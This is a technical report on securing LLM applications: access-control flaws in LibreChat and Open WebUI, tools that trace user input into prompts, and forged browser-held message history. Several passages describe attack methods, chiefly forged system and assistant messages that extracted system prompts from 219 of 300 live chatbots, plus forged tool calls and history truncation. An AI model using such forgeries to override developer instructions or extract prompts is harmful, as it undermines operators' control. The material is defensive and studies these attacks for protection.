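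OSV had reported the same mistake in another part of LibreChat ten weeks before the prompt flaw became public. According to its entry, *CVE-2025-7104* (2025), the code for agents, which are assistants that users configure, copied any extra fields in a request into the database, including the author and the access level. Security catalogues call this pattern mass assignment, and a reviewer who finds one instance should search for every other place where a handler passes on a whole request body.

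The LibreChat developers fixed the prompt flaw in version 0.8.1. The release notes (LibreChat, 2025) list new code for prompt group updates under features, not bug fixes. If that entry is the repair, as its wording suggests, an administrator who read only the list of fixes would have missed it. The published vulnerability records are a better source for finding out which old versions are vulnerable.

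A web framework can also expose a value that the client does not normally send. In Open WebUI, two functions that handle chat requests had a parameter named `bypass_filter`, which other parts of the program used to skip the check on who may use a model. FastAPI, the web framework, lets a request set such parameters through the URL. GitHub's *Authenticated users can bypass model access control via exposed query parameter* (2026) explains that any logged-in user could therefore set it and use models reserved for administrators. The developers had intended the parameter for internal use only, but nothing in its declaration enforced that. They removed the exposure in version 0.8.11, according to OSV's entry for the same flaw (2026).

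### Being able to read a prompt and being able to change it

A system prompt kept in server code can still reach the browser. In *Wild Chatbots*, an early report from the University of California, Santa Barbara project that led to Kaya's study, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues examined 20 chatbot plugins on 3,094 websites. Three of the plugins, used by more than 500 websites, exposed the system prompt in requests that the visitor's browser sent. The website owners had written these prompts on an administration page and had good reason to think they were hidden. Kaya and colleagues later found four plugins that exposed the owner's prompt in plain text. Together these appeared on about 1,200 websites in April 2025.

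A user can read a prompt that appears in a browser request, but can change it only if the server uses the copy it receives instead of loading its own. For two of the four plugins, Kaya and colleagues found no way for a visitor to add a system message, even though the visitor could read the existing one. An assessor should therefore edit the copy in the request, for example by adding a harmless formatting rule, and check whether the answers follow it. If they do, the prompt is user-controlled, no matter how well the owner protects the administration page.

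GitHub's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-45351, that let ordinary users read system prompts but not change them. When a user logged in, the page asked the server for a list of available models, and the reply included the system prompt that an administrator had set for each one. Exploiting the flaw took no skill because the browser made the request automatically. The developers fixed it in version 0.8.9. GitHub recommends that such a reply contain only the model's name and other details that are not sensitive.

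GitHub also lists manipulation of the model's input and output as an impact, but this contradicts its own severity rating for the flaw. Under CVSS, the usual rating scheme, GitHub rates the effect of CVE-2026-45351 as high on confidentiality (who can read something) and none on integrity (who can change it). That rating fits the mechanism, since the user received a copy of the prompt but gained no way to change the original. Someone who knows the exact wording of the rules may find it easier to write a message that gets around them, but still has to send that message in the user role.

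CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-66451* (2025) rates the LibreChat flaw the opposite way, with no effect on confidentiality and a high effect on integrity. Both flaws score 6.5 out of 10, so readers cannot tell from the score alone which kind of access a user gained. Raters can also disagree. GitHub, using a newer version of the scheme, rated the same flaw's effects on confidentiality and integrity as low.

Applications often confuse permission to use a model with permission to read its configuration, because "read" can mean "use". An Open WebUI administrator who wanted a group to chat with a model gave the group read access, which also let it fetch the model's system prompt. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2728*, the attempt to save changes failed, as it should. The reporter suggested a separate "use" permission, which is what most administrators mean to grant. The fault was also easy to miss from the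 interface, because one address listed only models the user could edit and so omitted this one, while another returned the full record to anyone who knew the model's ID.

According to the same report, `/api/models` did not reveal system prompts, although that endpoint leaked them in CVE-2026-45351. The two reporters probably tested different versions, so an inventory should record the version number, the date and the type of account the assessor used.

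Open WebUI has also had flaws that let users make unauthorized changes to models. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-44562* describes one in which a user with permission to import models could overwrite an existing model's system prompt by supplying that model's ID. The new prompt then shaped the answers that everyone using the model received. OSV's *Open WebUI missing authorization check at the model update function* (2026) describes another, found during a security test for a customer, in which a user could modify someone else's model even if its owner had marked it private. Neither attack depended on persuading the model, because the application stored the altered text in place of the developer's and sent it with the developer's authority.

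The drafting tool's row for the fixed instructions should have separate entries for who can read the text and who can change it. If the text is a constant in the server code, only people who can release new code can change it, though employees may still get the model to repeat it. If the company later moves the instructions to a settings page so that managers can edit them, the entry for who can change the text becomes a list of accounts, and the request that saves the page needs its own inventory.

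### What a tester sees and what a code reviewer sees

Thacker warns that an application's architecture is often not obvious from outside, and that in many cases people are "testing blind". Asking the model does not reliably fill the gaps. Kaya and colleagues tried to identify the models behind websites' chatbots by asking each chatbot for its training cutoff date. Many answers repeated dates from the website's documents or the owner's instructions, so the researchers abandoned the method. The same problem could mislead a tester about the drafting tool's `model` row.

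A tester sees the system as it runs, with its current settings and installed version. Anyone who recorded the traffic while logging in could see the leak in CVE-2026-45351. A reviewer who read only the code that assembles prompts could have missed it, because the fault was in the code that lists models for the page.

The `bypass_filter` parameter, by contrast, was easier to find in the code than by testing. The interface never sent it, so a tester would have had to guess its name, while a reviewer could find it in the function's declaration. But the reviewer had to know that FastAPI exposes such parameters to outside callers. A reviewer can also find rare branches that a tester may never trigger, such as a different prompt for customers with a premium contract.

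Reviewers miss anything outside the code they have. Ten of the 17 plugins in the survey sent visitors' messages to the plugin company's own server, which then called the model. A website owner who reviewed all the code on their own site would have found a script that loads a chat window, but not the code that builds the prompt. Prompts stored in a database or typed into a settings page are also absent from the code. Reading code also does not show how a model responds to a value, so a reviewer can prove that `tone` accepts any text but not that a sentence placed there changes the draft.

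Installing a private copy of the product gives a tester some of the reviewer's advantages. Kaya and colleagues did this with all 17 plugins, using a test website filled with product pages from well-known shops. They could set the system prompt, and they could see the finished request for the plugins that called OpenAI with their own key. A copy does not show how a particular company has configured the product, so the tester still needs to check the findings against the live system.

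The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. If the code rejects unknown tones but the running tool still writes a telegraphic draft, the company may be running an older version, or a second address may give access to the model without the check. If the code plainly inserts a field into the prompt but the tester saw no effect from it, the code is the better evidence, because a different model may respond to the value. One person can make this comparison in an afternoon if a single function builds the tool's prompt, but a larger code base needs software that traces the values automatically.

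## Tracing user input into prompts automatically

Tools that trace user input into prompts use *taint analysis*. Their developers mark the places where untrusted data enters a program as sources, and the operations where that data could do harm as sinks. The tool then analyzes the code without running it and reports each path from a source to a sink, through assignments, joined strings and function calls. A check that makes the data safe, called a barrier or sanitizer, ends the path. Security teams already use this method to find SQL injection, where user text becomes part of a database command. It also works for prompts once someone has decided which parts of a model request count as sinks.

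### User text in the system prompt

GitHub's analysis engine, CodeQL, searches a project's code with a large set of prepared queries. In July 2026 GitHub added one for JavaScript and TypeScript named `js/system-prompt-injection`, which it announced in *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection*. The query's help page, CodeQL's *System prompt injection*, demonstrates it on a small web service whose visitors pick a persona for a chat assistant. In outline, the faulty code does this:

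```javascript
const persona = req.query.persona;            // source: the web address
const rules = "Act as a " + persona;          // flow: joined to fixed text
const msg = { role: "system", content: rules }; // sink: a system message
```

Any visitor can set the persona to any text through the web address, and the server passes it to the model as the developer's instruction. The server also sends the visitor's chat message in the user role. The query flags the persona but not the chat message. Because a single function call carries both, the query has to check the `role` next to each piece of `content` to tell them apart. Anthropic's separate system field makes this easier.

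The help page describes two fixes. In the first, the developer moves the persona into a user message and writes a fixed system prompt that tells the model to adopt the persona but follow no other instructions in it. In the second, the server checks the persona against a list (pirate, teacher and poet) and rejects anything else, so the value can stay in the system prompt.

Both repairs clear the alert, but they do not protect equally. The first still lets the visitor's text reach the model, and the measurements of role placement showed that how often an attack fails depends on the model and the wording. The second prevents attackers from sending any text of their own through this field. A reviewer who finds an old alert closed should check which repair the developer chose.

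CodeQL also counts tool descriptions as sinks. In its second example, the server inserts a `topic` from the web address into the description of a lookup tool. A model can read tool descriptions as part of the developer's message, as in the gpt-oss format, so text placed there can steer it much as a system prompt does. The repaired version has a constant description that lists the three permitted topics. The model picks a topic when it calls the tool, and the tool's code checks the choice against the list before looking anything up. This check matters because a user's message can influence the argument the model writes.

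### Why a user message is a weaker finding

CodeQL rates the precision of the system-prompt query as high and runs it by default. The contributor who wrote it, BazookaMusic, proposed it along with a second query, `js/user-prompt-injection`, which reports user-controlled text in user messages. BazookaMusic (2026), in *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries* explains why the two need different treatment. Only the developer is supposed to write system prompts and tool descriptions, so user text almost never belongs there. User messages are meant to contain user text, so putting it there may be the whole purpose of the application. The second query is still useful because it lists every value that ends up in the prompt, including values the team had forgotten.

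The two queries also treat guardrails differently. A guardrail is a separate check, often another model, that tries to detect attacks before the text reaches the main model. The user-prompt query accepts OpenAI's guardrails client as a barrier, although a developer may have configured it badly. The system-prompt query does not, because a guardrail may miss an attack it has caught before.

*Prompt injection detection for python* (BazookaMusic, 2026) reports that the Python version of the CodeQL queries raised 86 alerts across a set of open-source projects, 3 for system prompts and 83 for user prompts. Anthropic's Opus model read the code behind each alert and judged 84 of them true and one false, because CodeQL had confused two classes named GPT. The remaining alert concerned a real route into a system prompt, but a validation library had already restricted the value to lower-case letters,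 digits and underscores, and CodeQL did not recognise the check.

On these figures, 82 of the 83 alerts from the supposedly imprecise query were true. But an alert counted as true if untrusted text reached a prompt in the stated role, even if no one could do harm with it. Seventeen of the true alerts came from one research assistant that, as intended, passes the user's question to the model at many points. The two true system-prompt alerts are more serious. Both came from NewsBlur, a news reader whose users write criteria for classifying text. The server inserts these criteria into the system prompt after checking little more than their length.

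The older completions interface does not fit this division. It takes a single block of text with no roles, so the developer's instructions and the user's words must share it. For that reason, CodeQL 2.26.0 moved the prompt of OpenAI's version of this interface from the system-prompt sinks to the user-prompt sinks (CodeQL, 2026). The change avoids a serious alert on every program that uses the interface, but it does not make the interface safer, since nothing marks the user's text as less authoritative than the developer's rules. An assessor should search for these calls by hand, because the default checks no longer report them.

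The user-prompt query is harder to find than the system-prompt one. BazookaMusic first filed it as experimental, then moved it to the regular collection in June 2026, while the proposal, pull request 21953, was still a draft. Its precision is marked low, which keeps it out of every standard set of queries. The July release notes refer to user-prompt sinks but list only the system-prompt query as new. A team that wants the broader list would therefore need to check whether its version of CodeQL contains the query, and select it by name.

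CodeQL's support for Python projects, such as the drafting tool's server, was further behind. GitHub added an experimental query, `py/prompt-injection`, in February 2026, according to *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026). BazookaMusic's proposal to replace it with the pair of system and user prompt queries was still open in July.

### Agent Audit

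*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a free scanner for Python programs that let a model use tools. The scanner looks for four ways of inserting user input into a system prompt: formatted strings, the `.format()` method, joining strings with a plus sign, and appending to an existing string. It also looks for passwords and keys left in files, and for risky settings in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

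Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. A finding inside a function that the model can call as a tool starts at 0.90, and one in an ordinary function starts at 0.55. If the code passes the value through a recognised safety check, the scanner multiplies the score by 0.2. Scores of 0.92 and above are meant to block a release, scores from 0.60 up to 0.92 produce a warning, and scores below 0.30 do not appear. Code that assembles prompts often sits in ordinary functions, so a team that reads only the warnings could miss findings there.

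Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 code samples in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10 with no false alarms. These results are little evidence of how well the scanner detects flaws in prompt construction, because 10 of the 42 vulnerabilities were MCP configuration faults, 12 were exposed credentials, and many of the others involved tools that run unsafe code. The researchers built the test set themselves and do not report a separate score for prompt construction.

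Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, whereas CodeQL follows it between functions. If one function in the drafting tool reads `tone` from the request and a second puts it into the prompt, Agent Audit cannot connect the two. It partly compensates by treating every function's parameters as untrusted, so it may still report the second function, but it would do so even if every caller passed a constant.

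### From the prompt to the model's answer

CodeQL's prompt queries and Agent Audit's prompt check stop when a value enters the prompt. The harm usually comes later, when the program acts on the model's answer by running a command, querying a database or sending a message. In the drafting tool, a customer's text could lead the model to call `get_ticket` with another customer's ticket number. An analysis can trace that route only by determining whether the ticket text influenced the model's output, and no source code shows what the model does with its input.

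A conventional tool can treat every answer as untrusted, which produces many false alarms, or treat none as untrusted, which misses every attack that passes through the model. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, built a system called PRISM to find a middle way. (The title refers to the point where data passes from a programming language into natural language and back.) They classified what happens to a placeholder, their term for a template slot, by how much of its content survives in the answer. The examples here apply their five levels to the drafting tool:

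| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The exact words | The draft repeats the customer's order number |
| Semantic | The meaning, in other words | "Has not arrived" becomes "the delay to your delivery" |
| Compressed | The main points | Two sentences sum up a long complaint |
| Signal | One property | The model marks the ticket as urgent |
| Blocked or absent | Nothing | The draft shows no trace of the value |

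The second dimension is whether the answer is ordinary prose, structured data or something a computer can execute. This matters because a command that does nothing in a sentence may run in a tool call. The researchers derived 15 labels from these two dimensions and added ten more after checking the first set against 200 real examples. The full collection contains 8,119 placeholder-answer pairs from open-source Python programs. A software agent reconstructed each prompt, guessed a plausible value for each placeholder and ran the prompt to get an answer.

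Three models from different companies labelled every pair, and PRISM keeps the labels that at least two of them support. Four labels mean that the value left no trace: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. If *L*(*p*) is the set of labels for placeholder *p*, and *N* is the set of those four, then

*p* reaches the answer if and only if *L*(*p*) ⊄ *N*

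So a value counts as reaching the answer if even one label is outside the four. PRISM treats the answer as untrusted if any untrusted placeholder reaches it. A second model then reads the program and judges whether the answer can reach the dangerous operation.

To test the whole chain, Xu and colleagues paired placeholders with dangerous operations in 62 files, forming 353 pairs. Human reviewers judged that an attacker could reach the operation through the placeholder in 110 of them. The table compares PRISM with two simpler methods. Precision is the share of reported routes that are real, recall is the share of real routes that are reported, and F1 combines the two. For the methods that use a model to read the code, the table shows the best result among four models.

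| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every answer as untrusted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model about the whole route at once | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM's rates correspond to about 7 missed routes and 39 false alarms. In their error analysis, the researchers count 17 of each, which matches none of their published rates, so it is safer to rely on the table. The labels probably account for only part of the gain. In the full collection, just 7% of placeholders had only labels from the four, so the second model must have removed most of the false alarms when it examined the code.

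Based on these results, the placeholders to check first are those the model uses to write program code. Attackers could reach the dangerous operation in 52 of 61 such cases, but in none of the 11 where the model wrote a general summary.

The researchers also reproduced six published flaws in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and ran PRISM on the code before and after each repair. PRISM was right all 12 times. The researchers had tried the attacks in all of the project's closed prompt-injection reports, but only these six still worked on the two models they used, because the models had become resistant to the rest. A label therefore applies to a prompt on a particular model, and a company that changes its model has to label its prompts again.

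### Using the model's attention

Labelling with several models is slow and expensive. According to *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), each model takes about 13 seconds and costs about 4 cents to label one placeholder. The paper's tool runs a model once over a recorded call and measures how strongly the answer drew on each placeholder, which takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. Zihao Xu is the first author of both studies.

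Sightline uses the attention weights *α*ₜ described earlier. For each attention head and each position in the answer, it adds up the weights on the placeholder's tokens:

*m*(*S*) = Σ *α*ₜ, for all tokens *t* in the placeholder *S*

In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, information moves between positions only through attention. Xu and colleagues proved that if no later position attends to a placeholder, a small change to the placeholder cannot change the answer. They checked this and their other theorems in the proof language Lean.

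A model may attend to text it does not use, such as a punctuation mark. A placeholder may also get almost no attention with its present value, yet change the answer completely with a different one. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier on labelled examples to recognise which patterns of attention mean that the model used the value.

The classifier gives each placeholder a score, and the user of the tool decides how many real flows it may miss. Suppose the limit *α* (here an error rate, not an attention weight) is 1%. The researchers take *n* groups of related code repositories, draw one known flow from each, and sort the scores. The threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

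*k* = ⌊*α*(*n* + 1)⌋

With 1,000 groups, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth lowest score. If new programs resemble the calibration programs, a randomly chosen flow falls below the threshold at most 1% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested Sightline with four small open-weight models on programs from 2,103 repository groups that they had not used in training. The content of 12 to 14% of placeholders did not reach the answer. Sightline correctly dismissed 43.9 to 65.6% of these placeholders, depending on the model, and missed about 1% of the real flows. The best competing method for each model dismissed 22.4 to 37.7% at the same setting. The researchers also planted distinctive values, such as names and numbers, in prompts to check the tool without relying on labels. Sightline reported all 476 that appeared in the answers.

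The attention weights of a hosted model are hidden, so Sightline can run the recorded call through an open model instead. This changed accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. But the test used the same four small open models in place of closed ones, so the result may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

The 1% is also an average. When Sightline was set to miss 5% of flows in a separate test, it missed 10.1% among the fifth of answers the model was most certain about. A program is likely to act automatically on short, confident answers such as "approve" or "urgent". The researchers suggest setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence, which kept the error rate in every group below 1%.

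Attackers raise a harder problem for both tools. Most of the values in these studies were ordinary ones that a model had guessed from the surrounding code. The calibration assumes that new cases come from the same mix, but attackers choose their text so that the model will use it. A placeholder that has no effect on the answer when it contains "French" may control the answer when it contains a paragraph of instructions. Sightline did hold up on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents. The researchers paired it with a policy that blocked any tool call with side effects if untrusted data had influenced it, and none of 34 attack calls got through. However, those attackers did not know about Sightline or adapt to it.

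### What the tools miss

A query can only recognise a sink if someone has written a description of it. CodeQL's prompt queries cover the libraries of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with LangChain and OpenRouter. While preparing the Python version, BazookaMusic found that CodeQL's description of OpenRouter's library used the wrong function names. The tests had not revealed the mistake because the test files contained the same wrong names. The queries also miss prompts sent through a company's own code for contacting a model provider until the company adds a description of that code.

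The analysis cannot trace input into prompts built in other services, for a similar reason. If the drafting tool's server sends the ticket to a separate prompt service, an analysis of the server's code can follow the ticket only as far as an ordinary web request. The prompt service needs its own analysis, which can treat every incoming request as untrusted but cannot tell which values came from a browser and which came from another program that had already checked them.

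A query can trace user input through a database when the same code base both stores the input and later reads it into a prompt. In PostHog, a product analytics platform, the Python query traced interview transcripts from the incoming request into storage and on into a later prompt. It would have missed this route if a different program had written the transcripts. Even a complete trace does not show which users are allowed to use the route. If administrators edit the system prompt on a settings page, for example, the application needs a route from the browser to the system prompt. In Open WebUI, ordinary users could overwrite a model's prompt because permission checks were missing along such a route, and a search for tainted text does not look for missing checks.

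Some fields exist only in the request. If a server forwards the browser's whole list of messages, the browser supplies the role as well as the text, so the server's code may have no line where the word "system" appears next to user text. A query that identifies sinks by their role would probably report nothing. A setting such as `model` also produces no alert, because it adds no text to the prompt. PRISM and Sightline work on completed calls, so they include whatever text arrived, but only for calls that somebody recorded or reconstructed. For the drafting tool, the traffic saved during the inventory is therefore the best place to look for a forwarded message list.

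## Message history sent by the browser

When the recorded traffic shows the browser sending a list of messages, the user can edit everything in it. Because model interfaces are often stateless, the list may contain every earlier turn of the conversation. If the support company adds a chat panel to the drafting tool so that an employee can discuss a draft over several turns, then by the third question the request includes the employee's first two questions, the model's two answers, the call to `get_ticket` and the customer's complaint. The model receives this list as part of the prompt and has no separate record of the conversation to check it against, although a developer may think of the list as a record of what happened.

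An employee who edits the message history could change the complaint or add an assistant turn in which the model agrees to a refund. If the server also trusts the role labels, the employee could add a system message. Microsoft described the same weakness in model interfaces in March 2025 and called it the Context Compliance Attack.

### Three places to keep a conversation

An application can keep the message history in the browser, on its own server or with the model provider. If the history stays in the browser, the developer doesn't have to run a database for it, and common toolkits for chat pages work this way by default. According to Pydantic's *UI Event Streams*, a guide to connecting its Python agent framework to web pages, two widely used clients send the whole conversation with every request. They are the AI SDK's `useChat` component and the client for AG-UI, a protocol between agents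 and user interfaces.

The difference between browser-held and server-held history takes only a few lines of server code:

```python
# browser-held: the request carries the whole conversation
messages = request.json["messages"]

# server-held: the request carries an ID and one new piece of text
history = load_conversation(request.json["chat_id"], owner=current_user)
messages = history + [{"role": "user", "content": request.json["text"]}]
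```

When the server holds the history, it writes the role label, so the new text can't change it. Provider-held history works similarly, except that the application sends the provider an ID instead of loading the turns itself. OpenAI offered this through Threads, and Anthropic has message threads in beta. Anthropic's threads are short-lived, so an application still needs its own copy of the history for an employee who comes back after lunch. If the application gets that copy from the browser, the user can rewrite the history again.

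| Design | What the browser sends | What a user can alter | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-held | The whole conversation | Every earlier turn, and often its role | Checks on every turn |
| Server-held | Conversation ID and new text | The ID and the new text | Storage, and a check on who owns the ID |
| Provider-held | Conversation ID and new text | The ID and the new text | A check on who owns the ID, and a copy for when the provider's expires |

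### Seventeen plugins on more than 10,000 websites

Kaya and colleagues measured how often real products have this flaw. They studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a chatbot without writing code, seven for WordPress and ten that work on any site. They searched for traces of the plugins in the page sources stored in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 10,417 websites using the plugins in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in April 2025, including sites run by local governments, universities and airlines.

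Eight of the 17 plugins included some or all of the message history in the browser's request, and none of the eight checked whether it was genuine. Seven accepted forged messages in both the system and assistant roles, and the eighth accepted only forged assistant messages. About 8,000 of the websites used one of these eight plugins. A forged system message did not replace the owner's prompt, so the model received two sets of developer instructions.

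The 8,000 websites contained a plugin's code, but some of their chatbots did not work. In automated checks, 76% of the chatbots that used the most common plugin worked, as did 53% of those that used the second most common. Fewer than 8,000 sites were therefore open to attack on a given day.

Owners had little chance of noticing an attack. The plugins' dashboards left out system messages, real or forged, and showed the chatbot's original greeting even if the attacker had deleted or replaced it. With three of the plugins, an owner could find the forged messages in the model provider's logs, but only if they knew to look there.

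### The test on 300 live websites

Kaya and colleagues tested forged history on 300 websites, picked at random from those using the most common plugin, by trying to obtain each chatbot's system prompt. As a baseline, they kept the genuine greeting and asked for the prompt in a user message, which worked on 1% of the sites. They then inserted a forged message telling the model to disclose its prompt, followed by a short user message asking for it. This worked on 56% of the sites when the forged message had the system role and on 55% when it had the assistant role.

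Altogether they obtained prompts from 219 chatbots, or 73%. That is higher than the result for either forged role alone, so some chatbots must have revealed their prompts under one role but not the other. The usual reason for failure was that the model refused.

The researchers could not see the real prompts, so they counted an answer as a success if it contained at least three sentences that looked like part of a system prompt, such as commands addressed to "you" or limits on the chatbot's behaviour. A model could have invented such sentences, but 76% of the prompts they collected were close variations on templates from the plugin's maker or other sources, which would be unlikely if the models had made them up.

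For the same reason, most of the leaked prompts contained nothing sensitive. The test matters more as evidence that a visitor's forged instructions reached the models with unusual authority. Of the prompts collected, 97% told the chatbot to refuse questions outside its purpose, so nearly all these owners relied on the model to follow their instructions over a visitor's.

Because the test involved other people's websites, the researchers included contact details in their requests. The address the requests came from led to a web page that explained the study and how to opt out. The researchers stayed within their own temporary chat sessions and left no lasting changes except entries in the plugins' logs. They kept the data within the team and reported the flaw to the plugin's developer through its bug bounty programme.

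### Which plugins were repaired

In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to the makers of all eight plugins, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most common plugin had moved message handling to its own server. It also issued stricter default prompts that forbid coding. The maker of the second most common plugin acknowledged the problem but kept the behaviour, explaining that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages". That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message. The researchers reported no fix for the other six.

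The only plugin that was fully fixed was on about half of the affected websites, by the August 2024 counts. The seven other plugins were on about 3,800 sites then and about 5,700 in April 2025, half a year after the researchers reported the flaw.

Two of the eight plugins each had more than ten published traditional vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection. Researchers had been examining their code, yet this flaw went unnoticed for nearly two years. A scanner for traditional web flaws would probably not have reported it, because the server expects to receive a list of chat messages.

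### How the AI SDK changed its default

Developers who write their own chat page can introduce the same flaw through a toolkit. Vercel's AI SDK, whose package name is `ai`, has a separate setting for the system prompt, but for years it also accepted system messages inside the message list. *ai is vulnerable to Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the security company Aikido's database, covers this behaviour. If an application passed the browser's list straight to the toolkit, users could add a system message that could override the developer's, without any warning from the toolkit.

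Vercel changed this in two steps:

| Version | A system message in the list | Effect of `allowSystemInMessages` |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6.0.169 | Accepted silently | Aikido lists the option as part of the later fix |
| From 6.0.170 | Accepted with a warning | `true` silences the warning, `false` causes an error |
| 7.0 | Rejected with an error | `true` accepts the message |

Aikido recommends upgrading to version 6.0.170, which it marks as the fix. But with the default settings, the forged message still reaches the model in that version, so upgrading helps only if someone reads the warning or sets the option to `false`. The AI SDK documentation for version 5 describes the same warning, so some version 5 releases probably have it too, although Aikido lists them all as affected.

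A team on version 6 might have set the option to `true` just to get rid of the warnings. If the team upgrades to version 7 without changing that line, it keeps the old behaviour and turns off the rejection that the change was meant to add.

Vercel's *Migrate AI SDK 6.x to 7.0* recommends setting the option to `true` for stored conversations that already contain system messages, but warns that this is only for messages users cannot submit or edit. Messages from an application's own database do not necessarily meet this condition, though many developers would assume they do. In one example from Vercel's *Chatbot Message Persistence*, the server receives the full list from the browser, sends it to the model and then saves it, so the database contains whatever users sent. If a user added a system message before the upgrade, the application could load it afterwards as a trusted instruction.

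Even at its strictest setting, the AI SDK accepts assistant and tool messages in the list because ordinary conversations need them. In the test on live websites, forged assistant messages worked almost as often as forged system messages.

### Claude now accepts system messages mid-conversation

When Kaya and colleagues ran their experiments, Anthropic and Google still rejected extra system messages, which protected some applications without their developers having planned it.

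Anthropic withdrew this restriction on 28 May 2026. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) state that, starting with Claude Opus 4.8, developers can put system messages in the message list without a special header. Anthropic made the change to reduce costs. It can store the processed beginning of a conversation and reuse it for the next request, but editing the system prompt changes that beginning, so the model has to process everything again. Adding a new instruction at the end leaves the stored part intact.

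AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes the same change for Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, where older models still return an error. An application can therefore lose its protection when someone edits the model name, even if the rest of the code stays the same. Sometimes the provider prompts that edit. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 is on Anthropic's list of models that accept these messages. Amazon's list also includes Claude Sonnet 5, but Anthropic's does not, so a team using that model should test whether it accepts them.

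Anthropic restricts where a system message can go in the message list. It has to follow a user turn (or certain tool results), and it has to be either the last message or directly before an assistant turn. These rules catch programming errors but do not stop an attacker who controls the whole list, because the attacker can arrange the turns to fit.

The order of precedence makes a forged message more serious. When instructions conflict, later system messages override earlier ones, and system messages in the list override the main system prompt for the turns that follow. If the drafting tool forwarded the browser's list to Claude Opus 5.5, an employee's forged permission to offer refunds would, under the documented rule, override "Never promise a refund". The experiment by Kaya and colleagues has no system-role results for Claude, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

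Anthropic also trains Claude to resist system messages that seem to work against the user, but this doesn't help when the user is the attacker. In a beta feature, system messages can also add or remove tools during a conversation. If an application uses this feature to remove a tool and forwards a message list held by the browser, a user could delete the message that removed the tool.

An assessor should therefore treat a provider's error as evidence only about that model on that date. A simple test is to add a system message to the list with a harmless formatting rule, such as ending answers with the word "Regards", and to repeat the test whenever the model changes. The lasting fix is for the application's own code to reject roles that users have no right to supply.

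### Removing forged messages

The smallest fix is to remove system messages from the list the browser sends. Pydantic's framework does this by default and uses the developer's prompt instead. It also removes less obvious items, such as file links that use a cloud storage address instead of a web address, because the provider could fetch those files with the server's own credentials.

A user can also cause trouble by leaving the system prompt out of the history. According to Pydantic's documentation, an agent that receives such a history runs without its configured prompt and gives no warning. A fix that only looks for forged system messages would miss this. The framework has a feature that restores the prompt, but by default it keeps any system prompts already in the history, so a developer who does not trust the history has to set it to replace them.

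Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, a security page for an agent-building toolkit, warns that a forged tool result can give the model a false account of what a tool returned. It adds that in the toolkit's Python version, a forged tool call at the end of the history makes the program run that tool immediately, without calling the model first. Whoever forged the call chooses the tool and its arguments, so the model's training offers no protection against this.

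The page includes code that removes such calls from the end of the list. It has to repeat the check after each removal, because removing one call may leave another at the end. Tool results and ordinary text elsewhere in the list still reach the model.

Pydantic acknowledges that, even with this approach, "a client that can submit history can always fabricate it". A filter can detect disallowed roles, but a plausible assistant turn looks the same whether the model or the user wrote it.

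### Signing each turn

Kaya and colleagues suggest that the server sign each genuine message with a secret key and later reject messages without a valid signature. This would expose forged turns while leaving the history in the browser. The protection depends on what the signature covers, which they do not specify. If it covered only the text, a user could move a real answer into another conversation, change its role or reorder the turns.

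A stronger design computes a tag for each turn from everything that should stay fixed:

*t*ₙ = MAC(*k*, *c*, *n*, *r*ₙ, *m*ₙ, *t*ₙ₋₁)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function whose result, the tag, nobody can compute without the key *k*. The other inputs are the conversation's ID *c*, the turn's position *n*, role *r*ₙ and text *m*ₙ, and the previous turn's tag. The server recomputes the tags on each request. If a user edits, moves or deletes a turn in the middle, the tags no longer match.

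Users can still cut turns off the end of the history, because the tags on the first four turns of a real conversation are valid without the fifth. An employee could use this to erase a refusal and ask again. To prevent that, the server has to store the latest tag for each conversation, so tags don't remove the need for server-side storage.

Anthropic has a partial check of this kind. Its recent models return their reasoning in signed blocks, which the application sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 refuses a request if someone has changed an earlier message and the request includes a reasoning block from a later turn. This protects only conversations that still contain such blocks, and a user who controls the message list could leave them out.

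### Accepting only the newest message

The stronger alternative is to store the history on the server and accept only the new text from the browser. Microsoft recommends a version of this for AG-UI, in which the browser never contacts the agent directly. It sends plain text and simple preferences to a trusted server, which builds the message list and gives user text only the user role. The drafting tool's Generate button already works this way, since the browser sends three values and the server writes the messages.

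The server has to set the role itself, even when the browser sends only one message. In Vercel's example of sending only the last message, the server loads the earlier ones from storage and appends the message object it received. The example checks tool calls and other structured parts of the message, but it doesn't explicitly require the role to be "user". A developer who copies it should add this check, or a user may be able to submit an assistant message that the server then stores as genuine.

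The conversation ID also becomes a field that users can edit. An employee who replaces it with a colleague's ID could read or continue the colleague's conversation unless the server checks who owns that conversation. Vercel notes at the start of its guide that it leaves out authorisation. Microsoft advises generating the IDs on the server from secure random values and checking ownership before processing each request. Random IDs are hard to guess, but the ownership check is still necessary because IDs can leak through shared links or logs.

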